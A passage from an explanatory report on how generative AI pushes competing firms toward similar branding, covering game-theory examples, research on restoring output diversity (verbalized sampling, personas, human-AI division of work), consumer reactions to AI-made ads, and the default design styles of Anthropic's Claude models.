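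A customer whose taste no seller serves is like an applicant whom everyone rejects. If every coffee roaster in town uses the same cream-coloured page and gentle copy, people who dislike that style have no local alternative. The roasters may not notice, because they see only the customers they have.

### Two coffee roasters

Suppose two rival roasters each choose between a default look and a custom one. The default earns a roaster 10 if its rival looks different, but 5 if both use it. A custom look earns 8, minus its cost.

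| Choices | Total profit if custom costs 4 | Total profit if custom costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both default | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| One default, one custom | 10 + 4 = 14 | 10 + 7 = 17 |
| Both custom | 4 + 4 = 8 | 7 + 7 = 14 |

If a custom look costs 4, a roaster that switches to one cuts its own profit from 5 to 4, so neither switches. Yet the switch would raise the other roaster's profit from 5 to 10. A company that owned both brands would pay for it, but an independent roaster has no reason to, because the gain goes to its rival.

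If switching costs 1, it raises a roaster's profit from 5 to 7, so one of them switches. The other keeps the default and now earns 10. Each would rather its rival paid to switch, and if they decide at the same time, they may still end up alike. When a rival chooses the default 60% of the time, a roaster earns an average of 7 with either look. If both roasters choose at random, each picking the default 60% of the time, they will both have the default look 36% of the time.

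A roaster switches to a custom look if it costs less than 3, but switching raises the roasters' total profit whenever the look costs less than 8. If the cost is between 3 and 8, the roasters keep the same look even though variety would earn them more in total.

Firms are more likely to leave the default when they have more competitors. Suppose there are ten roasters. Those that use the default split 10 equally, and each roaster can instead choose its own custom look, which costs 4 and leaves a profit of 4. Two roasters stay with the default and earn 5 each, because a third would earn only 3.3 there. The other eight choose custom looks, for a total profit of 42. The total would be highest, at 46, if only one roaster used the default.

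### Competition among users of a generator

Raghavan's *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) developed this idea into a general model. Each producer uses a generator to make one of many types of content. Each type has a value, and producers who make the same type earn less. Producers can't pick a type directly, but they can change the prompt or the temperature to make the generator's answers more or less varied. They can't change which answers are more likely than others.

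In Raghavan's simplest case, there are two producers and two types, worth 3 and 2. Suppose the types are slogans about a morning ritual and slogans about the farm where the coffee grows, and that two roasters with the same kind of slogan split its value. If a rival writes about the ritual with probability p, the average earnings are:

ritual: 3 − 1.5p

farm: 1 + p

These are equal when p is 0.8. Neither roaster can then gain by changing only its own behaviour, which economists call an equilibrium. The table compares this equilibrium with the case where both always use the ritual and with the best result they could get if both had to use the same probability.

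| Probability of the ritual slogan | Chance that the two match | Average total earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.0 |
| 0.8 (equilibrium) | 68% | 3.6 |
| 0.6 (best) | 52% | 3.8 |

Competition makes the slogans more varied, but not as varied as would be best. When both roasters choose the ritual, the second one earns 1.5, all of it taken from the first one's earnings. The second roaster has reason to count that as a gain, even though their combined earnings haven't risen. The best arrangement is p = 0.6, but it doesn't last because each roaster could still earn more by using the ritual more often.

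Raghavan proved that these results hold much more generally. Equilibrium becomes more varied as the number of competitors or the penalty for matching grows, but never more varied than the best outcome. The best outcome is worth at most twice as much as any equilibrium.

To test the predictions, Raghavan simulated games of Scattergories, in which players name something that fits a category and starts with a given letter. Under the usual rules, only unique answers score. Most of the simulations used a milder rule, in which players with the same answer split the point. Six small open models supplied the answers for 25 combinations of letter and category, and a seventh judged whether they were valid. At first, the players chose only the temperature. The equilibrium temperature rose with the number of players. Where an equilibrium existed, its temperature was no higher than the one that would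 have been best for everyone.

Llama 3.1 was the better model for a lone player, giving a valid answer 92% of the time at its best setting, compared with 68% for Phi-3.5. With more players, those using Phi-3.5 earned more because it gave many different valid answers. Llama 3.1 also gave varied answers at high temperatures, but much of the variety came from wrong ones. When players could choose between the two models, most picked Phi-3.5 once there was enough competition. A second simulation, in which four image generators competed to match real app icons, had similar results. The generator closest to the target on average didn't take the whole market, and the images became more varied as players were added.

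Raghavan concludes that homogenization is unlikely to persist in competitive markets, but this is less certain for brands, for three reasons. First, the simulations always calculated each player's best response rather than observing people running businesses. Second, a firm can avoid a crowded look only if it knows the look is crowded, and the students who built websites for real businesses hardly ever mentioned originality while they worked. Third, players in the simulations could stand out by switching models, which changed the answers far more than changing the prompt did. The simulations used six small models, however, and the most common answers from different companies' leading models are often the same.

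Competition also doesn't reduce sameness between firms that don't compete. In Raghavan's example, teachers who use AI to write homework have no reason to avoid each other's problems until someone publishes the solutions online. Similarly, a coffee roaster in Leeds and a dentist in Lyon lose no customers by having the same website, though a traveller may find the web duller for it.

### Whether AI makes it cheaper to be different

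In the two-roaster example, the outcome depends on the cost of a custom look. *One Tool, One Taste?* notes that a professional website used to require an agency's budget or weeks of skilled work, and can now be made through a conversation with an AI. If AI cuts the cost of a custom look from 4 to 1, one of the roasters will choose one, and the market will become more varied.

But AI makes the default cheaper too, and a firm's choice depends on how much more a custom version costs. Suppose a standard website used to cost 4 and a custom one 6. A roaster whose rival had the standard site would earn 1 by matching it (5 − 4) and 2 by buying a custom one (8 − 6), so it would buy the custom site. If AI cuts the costs to 0 and 4, matching earns 5 and the custom site earns 4, so the roaster would choose the standard site even though custom sites have become cheaper.

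The example also assumes that a custom look is different from everyone else's. If many firms ask the same generator for "something unusual" and get much the same result, they will pay extra for a look they still share. Firms may also find it hard to switch generators, because software written around a particular model's quirks can be costly to move to another, as Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*.

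No study has measured these costs for a group of competing firms, so it isn't clear whether AI has raised or lowered them. Producing a different page has certainly become cheaper, but deciding what should be different and checking that competitors don't already have it still take time and judgement.

### First impressions and long exposure

These models assume that customers reward a firm for being different. The best evidence comes from cars, where people's response to a design depends on how often they have seen it.

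Typical designs do well at first. *Gut Liking for the Ordinary* blended photographs of the fronts of 28 popular cars into an average image. It scored each car's typicality by its closeness to that image, and its complexity by the size of the compressed image file. Adding the two scores to sales forecasts improved the predictions by up to 19%, which doesn't mean that typical cars sell 19% more.

Jan Landwehr, Daniel Wentzel and Andreas Herrmann tested how repeated viewing affects people's preferences in *Product Design for the Long Run* (2013). According to The Auto Channel's *Atypical Cars Outsell Typical Cars in the Long Run* (2013), people saw invented car designs either five or fifteen times. After five viewings, they preferred the typical designs. After fifteen, they found the typical designs less attractive and tended to find the unusual ones more attractive. Sales of 28 car models in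 Germany followed a similar pattern. Typical cars sold better soon after launch, but unusual ones overtook them after about three years and were ahead in total sales after about five.

Twenty-eight models is a small sample, and a car is an expensive purchase that people see in the street for years. Few people will look at a roaster's website fifteen times, though they may well see its packaging that often. An emergency plumber's customers visit the site once, in a hurry, so the plumber probably has good reason to accept the default.

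A firm's patience matters as well. Suppose a custom look earns 4 in its first year and 12 in its second, and costs 1 a year. Over two years it nets 14, compared with 10 for a default look that a rival shares. But after one year it has netted only 3, compared with 5, so a manager who reviews the results then will go back to the default. Tests that compare two designs by clicks over a few days are likely to have the same bias, since they mostly measure first impressions.

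Very unusual designs are also risky. In *Crafting the Perfect Aesthetic*, Liu, Li and colleagues analysed the fronts of 202 car models from 33 brands sold in the US between 2003 and 2010. Buyers preferred designs that were neither too typical nor too different from competing cars. Designs that were too typical could bore them, and designs that were too different could be hard to categorise.

The same study gives the clearest evidence that a distinctive look helps a brand commercially. Buyers were more sensitive to the price of typical-looking cars because they could switch to something similar. Advertising for such a car could also help people remember its competitors. When a car resembled others from the same brand, buyers recognised it more easily and cared less about its price. The researchers estimated that Lexus could raise its market share by 8% to 13% if it used one style of grille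 on all its models. This estimate comes from a statistical model, not an actual redesign, and brands that design their cars consistently may be well run in other ways. None of these car studies covers logos, typefaces or slogans, the things a small firm is most likely to get from a generator.

### How buyers react to AI-made work

Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, showed each of 800 Americans one of four pairs of advertisements for an invented phone. Each pair had one advertisement made by people and one by AI, and each pair used a different sales technique. Overall, 59.1% preferred the AI advertisement and 40.9% the human one.

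| Technique | Preferred the AI advertisement |
|---|---|
| Expert endorsement | 63.0% |
| Popularity with other buyers | 62.5% |
| Rational argument | 59.5% |
| Limited availability | 51.5% |

The last result was too close to an even split to count as a preference. People who chose the AI versions often called them professional or inspiring, or praised how well the picture and text went together. An author with no advertising training selected the AI versions used, so a professional might have found better ones.

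The experiment measures what a firm gains from AI advertising when its competitor doesn't use it, as if only one of the roasters had the default look. If both phones had come with polished, aspirational AI advertisements, the advantage might have disappeared, and the study can't show how much would have remained. Participants also saw each advertisement only once, which favours typical designs, judging by the evidence on cars.

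After choosing, the participants guessed which advertisement was AI-made, and 58.4% were right. Those who guessed right were almost evenly split, with 50.3% having preferred the AI advertisement and 49.7% the human one. Among those who guessed wrong, 71.5% had preferred the AI advertisement. Meguellati and colleagues treat this gap as a penalty for being recognised as AI. They say AI still won because 50.3% is more than the human advertisements' 40.9%, but the 40.9% is a share of all participants, not just those who recognised the AI advertisement. Some of the gap may also have arisen because people who disliked an advertisement guessed for that reason that AI had made it.

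In surveys, people are much more negative. A Harris Poll found that 78% of consumers think AI makes advertisements feel less authentic, and 73% would be less likely to trust one they suspected was AI-generated (*Poll finds AI labels can undercut trust in advertising*, 2026). *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (Ray, 2026) reports that most Americans view the practice negatively, but are more accepting when AI supports creativity than when it replaces people's images and voices. Many consumers also lose trust in a brand when its advertisements look AI-made, according to MediaPost's *Consumers Want AI To Shop For Them, Not Sell To Them* (2026).

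The surveys and the experiment conflict less than they seem to. People asked about AI advertising probably think of bad examples, because they don't notice the good ones. When a survey separated the two, 42% said that low-quality or "uncanny" AI advertisements harmed their opinion of a brand, while 40% viewed polished ones positively, according to MediaPost's *Quality, Context Of AI Is Important To Marketers, Consumers* (2026). Similarly, AI-generated images in display advertising did better on clicks than human-made ones only if they didn't look like AI.

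As more firms use a generator, they may have more reason to avoid the most recognisable features of its output, because buyers have more chances to learn what that output looks like.

### Promising human-made work

Some firms have made avoiding AI part of their brand. In 2024 the toiletries brand Dove promised never to use AI to represent real women in its advertising. In 2025 the underwear brand Aerie made a similar promise about AI-generated people. Both promises concern images of people, where Americans seem least willing to accept AI, according to the Gallup survey.

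The promise is a way to depart from the default, and it helps a brand most when rivals can't or won't make it. If every underwear brand promised real models, the promise wouldn't set any of them apart. The surveys suggest such promises have an audience, but they measured attitudes, and people don't always buy what they say they prefer.

Buyers also have trouble telling whether an advertisement was made with AI. In the phone experiment, older participants cared more about authenticity than younger ones, yet those aged 65 and over spotted the AI advertisement only 49% of the time. An explicit promise may therefore matter more to older buyers than how the advertisement looks, provided they believe it. A firm that broke its promise might go undetected for a while, but it would have a lot to lose if someone found out.

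Human-made pictures can also look alike, because a photographer can shoot real models in the same warm light and poses as every competitor. A promise to avoid AI tells customers how a firm made its pictures, and customers may value that for its own sake, but it doesn't make the pictures easier to recognise.

### Where sameness helps

Raghavan's results apply only where firms lose by matching each other, and in some parts of a business they gain by it. Customers who have learned to use one online checkout can easily use another like it, so each shop benefits when others follow the same layout.

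Suppose a standard checkout earns a shop 8 if its rival also uses it and 6 if not, while a custom checkout earns 7 whatever the rival uses. Two shops earn 16 in total if both choose the standard checkout and 14 if both choose custom. But if both have custom checkouts, a shop that switches alone sees its profit fall from 7 to 6, so both gain only if they switch together. A generator that gives every shop the same checkout can move them both to the standard without any agreement between them.

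The same may be true of forms, menus and booking pages, and of category conventions such as green packaging for health snacks. A coffee roaster could reasonably accept the default checkout page and spend its design budget on its bags, which regular customers see every morning.

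## Which methods restore variety, and by how much

A roaster that wants its packaging or website to stand out can change its requests, change which parts of the job people do, or supply its own material to the generator. Other remedies are up to the companies that build the tools. Most tests of these methods measure how varied a set of answers is, but a firm needs an answer that its competitors don't also receive.

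### More specific requests

The simplest remedy is to write a more specific brief. If the brief names the farm, the typeface and the shop's odd opening hours, the generator can't fill in those details with its defaults.

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* tested several ways to get more varied product ideas from AI. The products were for college students and had to be priced under $50. Adding a randomly chosen persona or design constraint to each request raised variety almost to the human level. Telling the model to reason step by step also worked, as did pooling ideas from different companies' models. Without these methods, newer models produced more varied ideas than older ones but less varied ideas than people. Increasing the number of ideas from 100 to 1,000 also helped. The AI's ideas then covered almost as wide a range as people's, though some kinds of human ideas rarely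 appeared among them.

A firm that uses these methods may be able to accept some loss of quality. In the same research, GPT-4's ideas scored higher than human ideas for purchase intent and were seven times as likely to be in the top 10%.

Personas restored much less variety in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026). The researchers described each of 644 real writers to a model, including their age, education and first language, and asked it to write metaphors as that person. The best of three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75% of the variety of people writing without AI. Raising the temperature increased variety only up to a limit. GPT-4o mini exceeded that limit at a temperature of 2, but one word in seven was then gibberish. Personal details may change a metaphor less than a design constraint changes a product.

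Users can also ask for something different each time. In a study of ideas for reusing waste, people told the model after each answer to choose a new problem and a new solution. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, the resulting ideas matched a human crowd's ideas in novelty and beat them in overall quality. But raters judged novelty one idea at a time, and the AI-assisted ideas were still markedly more alike than the crowd's.

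### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling, in which a user who wants one slogan asks the model for five, each with its probability, and tells it to sample from the full range of possible answers. In a stricter version, the user asks only for answers with a probability below 0.10. The user then picks one or has a program draw one at random.

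This works because post-training makes a model favour its most likely response to each request. When asked for one slogan, the model tends to give the most likely one. Asking for a set of slogans with probabilities can give the user some variety even if the model is as predictable as before, because the most likely response is then a plausible set containing several slogans.

In the earlier example with three equally good slogans, strong post-training raised the chance that two firms receive the same one from 38% to 64%. If the model instead lists all three with their original probabilities, and each firm draws one using those probabilities, the chance of a match falls back to 38%.

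The example assumes that the stated probabilities resemble those of the base model. Zhang and colleagues checked this indirectly by asking models to name US states. With an ordinary prompt, models kept returning a few states, such as California and Texas. With verbalized sampling, Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities were close to the frequencies of the state names in a large collection of training text.

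In creative writing, the method produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct requests did, measured with embeddings. People also noticed a difference when they rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer per request | A plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
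| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list, and asking for probabilities added little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling does about as well as a plain request for all the answers, or worse. On simple questions with up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o scored 92.8% for coverage with the plain request and 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. Writing slogans is more like the poem and story tasks than like these questions, which have many correct answers that a model can list.

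An AI judge gave somewhat lower scores to answers from the standard version of verbalized sampling, but the drop was smaller for larger models. Also asking for step-by-step reasoning improved both variety and quality in the larger models. Verbalized sampling did not restore all the variety lost in post-training. In a test on poems, it kept 67% of the base model's variety, compared with 24% for direct requests.

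In *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models*, Luo, King and colleagues compared model answers with human ones. They collected five answers to each of 100 prompts and counted how often all five were distinct. All five were distinct for 85% of prompts with verbalized sampling, 82% with human answers and 15% with ordinary requests. Verbalized sampling therefore reached the human baseline on this measure, but the measure covers only five answers at a time. Luo and colleagues argue that methods of this kind start to produce repeated answers when users ask for many more.

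### Dividing the work between people and AI

Teams can also choose when to use AI. The usual advice is that people should come up with the ideas and AI refine them. Dong and Yakura tested this by asking their 644 writers for metaphors about things like a boring class or a messy room. One group worked without AI. Another received five complete metaphors from GPT-4o before writing. The third wrote their own metaphors, and GPT-4o then suggested explanations for them.

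The table shows how close the average metaphor was to the centre of its group, so a lower number means more variety.

| Writers | No AI | AI suggests metaphors | AI suggests explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Dong and Yakura found that metaphors became more alike when AI supplied them. When people wrote their own, variety was indistinguishable from the level without AI, which is unsurprising because the AI had no part in writing those metaphors. When the comparison included the explanations, which the AI had helped to write, the texts in both AI groups were more alike than those written without it, and the two groups didn't clearly differ. A team that comes up with its own ideas and uses AI to help write them up may still end up with the same brand voice as everyone else.

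Writers also had a reason to prefer AI that suggested metaphors. These suggestions raised ratings for aptness and explanation by about 3 to 4 points out of 100 for both native and non-native speakers, and raised native speakers' novelty ratings by nearly 5 points. When AI suggested only explanations, native speakers kept some of these gains, but non-native speakers had no clear gain.

Non-native English speakers who used the AI in their own language and had it translate their answers into English wrote slightly more varied metaphors than those who used it in English. Participants chose which language to use, so the comparison is only suggestive, but an international firm could easily try this.

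Boussioux and three colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East article, which brings together four of their studies. In a contest to write cartoon captions, variety fell when AI generated the ideas but stayed near the human level when AI only helped choose among people's ideas. In a story-writing experiment, stories that AI drafted from people's ideas were almost as varied as fully human ones, and more varied than those that people and AI worked on together throughout. Readers also rated stories more highly when people kept control of the ideas.

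In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) compared ways of dividing the writing of short stories and scientific hypotheses between people and AI. They collected 50 texts for each task and each way of dividing the work. When AI supplied ideas and people wrote the final text, the hypotheses were more varied than those written without AI, and the stories were only slightly less varied. When people supplied ideas and AI wrote the text, both were less varied than work written without AI. Variety was also below that level when people wrote a full draft and AI finished it, although this produced better work than having people finish the AI's draft.

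The studies may disagree partly because they counted different things as an idea. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, the AI suggested complete metaphors that writers could submit unchanged, while Nguyen and colleagues' participants had to turn an idea into a text. In both, variety suffered most clearly in the parts that AI could write. That doesn't explain why AI drafting did so little harm in the story experiment that Boussioux and colleagues describe, so the best order for human and AI work remains unsettled. The cautious choice for a brand is to have people choose the idea and write the final wording, and to use AI in between to criticise or select.

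The stage at which designers use AI also affects how long they take. In *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process*, using AI to find ideas made designers' work more creative and slowed them only slightly. When trained designers used it to carry out a design, they took 57% longer and the result was no more creative, apparently because the AI's way of working clashed with theirs. Novices did benefit at that stage. The study didn't measure how much the designs resembled each other, so an agency that uses AI early might get more creative designs and still lose variety across its clients.

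### Slowing the user down

People building websites often have no team and no separate stage for ideas. Shin and colleagues therefore propose "productive friction", deliberate pauses in which the user has to make a choice. Before building a site for a café in São Paulo, for example, a tool could show contrasting mood boards and ask which suits the place. *One Tool, One Taste?* suggests asking for a palette, a reference image or a description of what the site should not look like. In its recordings of students at work, the students sat idle for 61% of the time the tool spent generating, so users could answer such questions then without losing time.

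Neither proposal has been tested with users, so any gain in variety is a guess. People in a hurry may click the first mood board, and if every café sees the same four boards, the tool will just offer four defaults instead of one. The experiments on metaphors and captions give some indirect support for a different kind of friction, requiring people to write down their own ideas before they open the assistant.

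### Brand guidelines and fine-tuning

Firms can supply material a generator wouldn't otherwise have, such as a brand guidebook, past work or a design system (a company's rules and reusable parts for its interfaces). Shin and colleagues suggest that tools for organisations should require this material, compare each draft with the firm's existing designs and flag differences, such as rounded corners where the brand uses sharp ones.

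Giving the generator brand guidelines would make a brand more consistent, but not necessarily more different from its competitors. Suppose two roasters use AI to make their pages, and average similarity is 0.60 between pages from the same roaster and 0.50 between pages from different roasters. Both then supply guidelines, and similarity within each roaster's pages rises to 0.85. If both sets of guidelines ask for warm colours, honest language and plenty of white space, similarity between the two roasters' pages might rise to 0.75. Each roaster now looks far more consistent, but the gap between the two measures is still 0.10, and customers may find the roasters no easier to tell apart.

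To check for difference, the tool would also have to compare drafts with rivals' pages. Apparently no one has published an experiment that gave competing firms' guidelines to a generator and measured both kinds of similarity. In the experiment with campaigns for lab-grown steak, giving the model a profile of each user barely changed average distinctiveness.

Facts about customers may help more than rules about style. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, one of the most successful methods was to have people identify unmet needs and AI propose solutions. A coffee roaster could give the generator its customers' complaints, which a competitor is unlikely to have. This extrapolates from product ideas, though, and nobody has tested it on brand copy.

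Fine-tuning goes further by continuing a model's training on the firm's own examples. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that this can bring the variety of the model's output closer to that of the examples. A brand's examples usually share one voice, so successful tuning may well make the firm's own copy less varied. Whether it also sets the firm apart from others depends on how distinctive its past work is, since a model tuned on years of stock phrases will produce more of them. A small archive may also leave the model's usual choices in place, as single examples of implausible metaphors did in Fortier and colleagues' experiment.

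Prompting can sometimes match fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues had models play people deciding how much to give to charity. GPT-4.1 with verbalized sampling reproduced the spread of real donations as well as a small Llama model fine-tuned on real conversations. A firm could try prompting first because it is cheaper, although producing a realistic range of donations is a very different goal from producing a recognisable voice.

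### What toolmakers can change

Website tools usually return one finished design. *One Tool, One Taste?* proposes that they first offer several designs in clearly different styles, so that the user chooses a direction instead of approving a default. It cites earlier research in which designers who developed several alternatives in parallel produced more varied work without harming the results. Shin and colleagues suggest a menu of style adapters, which are small additions to a model that each steer it towards a particular tradition, such as Korean ink painting.

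Users may not object to more variety. In the live test at Google Labs, they asked for corrections about as often when the design tool chose among more varied themes as when it chose among less varied ones. A tool could also show users how many similar layouts it had generated that week, preferably for businesses in the same trade or town, since customers will compare those. No one has tested whether such a warning would change what people publish.

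Model developers can change a model's design defaults, as Anthropic has done with Claude, or reward variety during training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several training methods. One keeps good but rare answers when choosing training examples, another gives unique answers more weight, and a third rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness.

The earlier formula for typicality bias shows how a reward for rarity could work. There, raters add a bonus of α × log p(y) for familiar answers. Suppose the developer subtracts γ × log p(y), so that rarer answers earn more. The result is:

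new probability of y ∝ p(y)^(1 + (α − γ)/β) × exp(merit(y)/β)

Suppose α equals β in the example of the three equally good slogans. Without the correction, the power is 2 and two firms get the same slogan 50% of the time. If γ equals α, the power is 1 and they get the same slogan 38% of the time, as with the base model. If γ is twice α, the power is 0, so all three slogans are equally likely and the two firms get the same one 33% of the time.

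At a power of 0, however, the model's output is no longer weighted toward ordinary language, and only the merit score keeps out nonsense. Reward models make mistakes, so a strong reward for rarity could let bad copy through. A correction that only cancels the raters' bias also can't help where the base model is already repetitive, as some are with metaphors about time. Luo and colleagues add that training for variety requires new, usually expensive data, which limits what the model can learn.

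It isn't clear whether developers' other work is reducing the problem. Luo and colleagues found that newer models gave narrower answers to ordinary requests, which they blame on training aimed at accuracy, but *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* found that newer models were more varied. The two studies used different tasks and models.

### When every firm uses the same remedy

If every roaster tells its generator to avoid "your morning ritual", they may all get the next most likely phrase. Similarly, when Parikh asked for an unusual fruit, the answer was often durian. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that rewording a request increased the variety of each model's answers more than it increased the differences between models.

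Verbalized sampling has had a partial test of this kind. Zhang and colleagues measured variety among 30 answers, collected five per request. Of the 435 possible pairs, 375 (86%) compare answers from separate requests. The reported gains therefore mostly reflect differences between requests that used the same prompt, as different firms might. This is encouraging, but a firm publishes only one of its five answers, and its choice can undo some of the benefit.

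Suppose there are 20 possible slogans and each firm receives a random five. If each firm picks one of its five at random, two firms will choose the same slogan 5% of the time. If all firms have the same taste and pick the best of their five, two firms will match about 15% of the time.

Remedies that differ from user to user should hold up better. Luo and colleagues add a random common noun to each request and start each sentence of the answer with three random letters. For a request about world history, the letters "Tib" might lead to Tibetan sky burials. Across 50 runs, the 250 ideas produced this way fell into 244 distinct clusters, compared with 35 for ordinary requests. When they asked for five interesting battlefields 1,000 times, ordinary requests produced 19 different ones and the random method produced 1,307. On the earlier test with 100 prompts, the method gave five distinct answers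 for 95% of prompts, well above the human figure.

They also tried adding fixed phrases to every request to encourage variety, but the random method did better. With the newer models, nearly all of its answers were relevant, though the researchers chose to leave quality for users to judge. The method costs about twice as much to run because a second pass corrects the grammar. That pass doesn't check facts, so a firm would have to check them itself.

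Nguyen and colleagues come closest to testing a shared remedy on work that people helped to make. Their assistant drew on five models and a collection of personas instead of one fixed model. They estimated how varied the work would be if different shares of people used it. In most arrangements, the work was more varied than with the single model, and in several cases it was most varied when only some people used the assistant. They simulated adoption by mixing texts from separate experiments, so nobody in the study could see a rival's work or choose whether to use AI.

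No published test seems to have tracked the copy or designs that competing firms publish when they all use the same prompt to increase variety. Such a test could give half the firms in a trade one shared prompt and each of the other firms a different one, let them all choose what to publish, and compare how easily customers confused the brands in each half.

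## How model developers influence commercial taste

The company that develops a generator can change what every customer receives, while a single customer, such as a coffee roaster, can change only its own requests. The usual look of an AI-made web page changed between 2025 and 2026, and Anthropic has published fairly detailed advice about it. This makes it possible to trace one default from its supposed origins to when designers began to avoid it.

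### From purple to cream

The first widely recognised AI look for websites was purple. West's *Why Every AI-Built Website Looks the Same (Blame Tailwind's Indigo-500)* describes a typical page with a purple gradient, the typeface Inter, rounded cards with faint shadows and three feature boxes with icons. West expects at least two of any three AI-made pages to look like this, based on impression rather than a count.

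The usual explanation for indigo in AI-generated interfaces involves Tailwind, a popular code library for styling web pages. In August 2025 its creator, Adam Wathan, publicly apologised for making every button in Tailwind's example designs indigo-500 five years earlier, which he said had turned every AI-generated interface indigo too. GradientsHub's *AI Color Trend* treats the apology as a joke but describes how the colour spread. In its account, tutorials and open-source projects copied the indigo buttons, model developers collected those pages as training data, and models learned that indigo was the normal colour for a website.

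The indigo buttons and the apology are documented, but the rest of the Tailwind story is a guess. The Fountain Institute's *7 Tells that a UI is AI-Generated* offers another possible explanation, that purple-to-blue gradients were already the most common kind in marketing for technology products. Both could be true, but neither explains the use of the Inter typeface, and the second doesn't directly explain buttons in one solid colour. A model that only matched its training data would use indigo no more often than web designers do, so some later stage of training probably amplified it. Researchers could test the Tailwind story by training a model twice and replacing the indigo in the training data with another colour for one of the runs.

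Anthropic responded with a block of text, published in *Prompting best practices*, that customers can add to their requests. It tells Claude to avoid Inter, Roboto, Arial and purple gradients, and to choose distinctive typefaces instead. It also warns that Claude still tends to settle on common choices across different pages, such as the typeface Space Grotesk. So Anthropic already knew that steering Claude away from one common choice could lead it to another. The company also offers this kind of advice in a plugin, described in *Frontend Design*, that switches on automatically when someone asks Claude to build an interface.

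On April 17, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Design, a tool that makes web pages, slides and other visual work from a description. In June, Kyle Chayka, who had written about AirSpace ten years earlier, described a new look in an article for The New Yorker. Pixel Envy's *The Claude Aesthetic* quotes his list of its features: beige and cream backgrounds, rust-coloured accents, large serif typefaces with italics for emphasis, widely spaced subheadings and bars of text like a news ticker. WIRED's *AI Has Come for Serif Fonts* reports that some people call the style "tasteslop" because it seems sophisticated only on the surface.

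Anthropic gives a very similar description in *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, a guide to one of its 2026 models. The company acknowledges that the model has a consistent house style of warm off-white backgrounds, serif headings, italics for emphasis, and terracotta or amber accents. The style appears in slides as well as websites. Anthropic considers it suitable for publications, hotels, restaurants and portfolios, but a poor fit for financial, medical or business software.

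Independent observers noticed the cream look, and the developer confirmed that it was a default. Nobody seems to have measured how common it has become on commercial websites. Anthropic's current list of guides mentions design defaults for only two models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, but its newer models may still have a default look.

### Why banning a look can produce another

Anthropic warns that general instructions such as "don't use cream" tend to move Opus 4.8 to another fixed palette instead of making its designs more varied. To see how this can happen, suppose a model uses purple for 60% of its pages, cream for 25% and three other palettes for 5% each. If an instruction rules out purple and the model chooses among the rest in the same proportions as before, the shares change as follows.

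| Palette | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Purple | 60% | 0% |
| Cream | 25% | 62.5% |
| Each of three others | 5% | 12.5% |
| Chance that two clients get the same palette | 43% | 44% |

The ban removes the look that people complained about, but two clients are as likely to match as before.

It isn't clear whether cream replaced purple in this way. Opus 4.8 defaults to the cream look even without instructions to avoid purple, so instructions alone probably don't explain the change. Something in the model's training must have changed too, and Anthropic hasn't said what.

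Anthropic recommends two other approaches and says both work reliably. One is to describe a specific alternative, such as a page for a supplement brand with five exact shades from silver-grey to near-black, an angular typeface and corners with a four-pixel radius. The other is to have the model propose four visual directions, each with a background colour, an accent colour and a typeface, and let the user pick one before the model builds anything. Anthropic says this second approach produces meaningfully different directions when repeated, but it gives no measurements. A published example can also become a default if many firms copy it without changing the details.

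### Anthropic's own colours

The cream look resembles Claude's own branding. Nguyen's magazine article *The Artisans of AI*, produced in partnership with Anthropic, describes that branding as soft beige tones, hand-drawn illustrations and a serif typeface. Anthropic designers Everett Katigbak and Kyle Turman worked on it for Claude's early interface. They wanted the software to feel handmade and personal, partly so that users would trust it more.

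The colours can be compared by their codes, which specify the amounts of red, green and blue light, each on a scale from 0 to 255. Anthropic's guide gives an approximate code for Opus 4.8's default background, and two unofficial catalogues of web designs, HagiCode and everyonesdesign, give codes for the background in Claude's branding.

| Background | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8's default | 244 | 241 | 234 |
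| Claude's branding, according to HagiCode | 245 | 244 | 237 |
| Claude's branding, according to everyonesdesign | 250 | 249 | 245 |

The model's default is closer to HagiCode's figure than the two catalogues are to each other. Both catalogues also list a reddish-orange accent. But all warm off-whites are close together on this scale, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks. A firm that wanted a paper-like background could easily choose a color within a few points of these numbers without thinking of Claude.

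The resemblance has several possible explanations. The training data may have included pages that use or discuss Claude's branding. People at Anthropic who judged designs during training may share the taste of those who designed the brand. Or the brand and the model may both follow a wider fashion. Keya Vadgama, a designer who writes about typefaces, told WIRED that the AI companies Runway, Perplexity and Manus had adopted similar lettering. She thinks serifs appeal to such companies because they suggest handwriting and make AI seem less cold. Ali Qadeer, who chairs a graphic design programme in Toronto, compares Claude's background to the page of a book.

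Vadgama and Qadeer explain why an AI company would choose this style to seem less like a computer, but not why its model would give the same style to a dentist, who doesn't have that need. Another guess in the WIRED article is that models pick up serifs by training on each other's output. Comparing successive Claude models with models from companies with different branding would help to separate these explanations. If models from a company with a black-and-white brand started using more cream at the same time, a common fashion or shared training data would be a more likely cause than the company's branding.

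### Designers who changed their own sites

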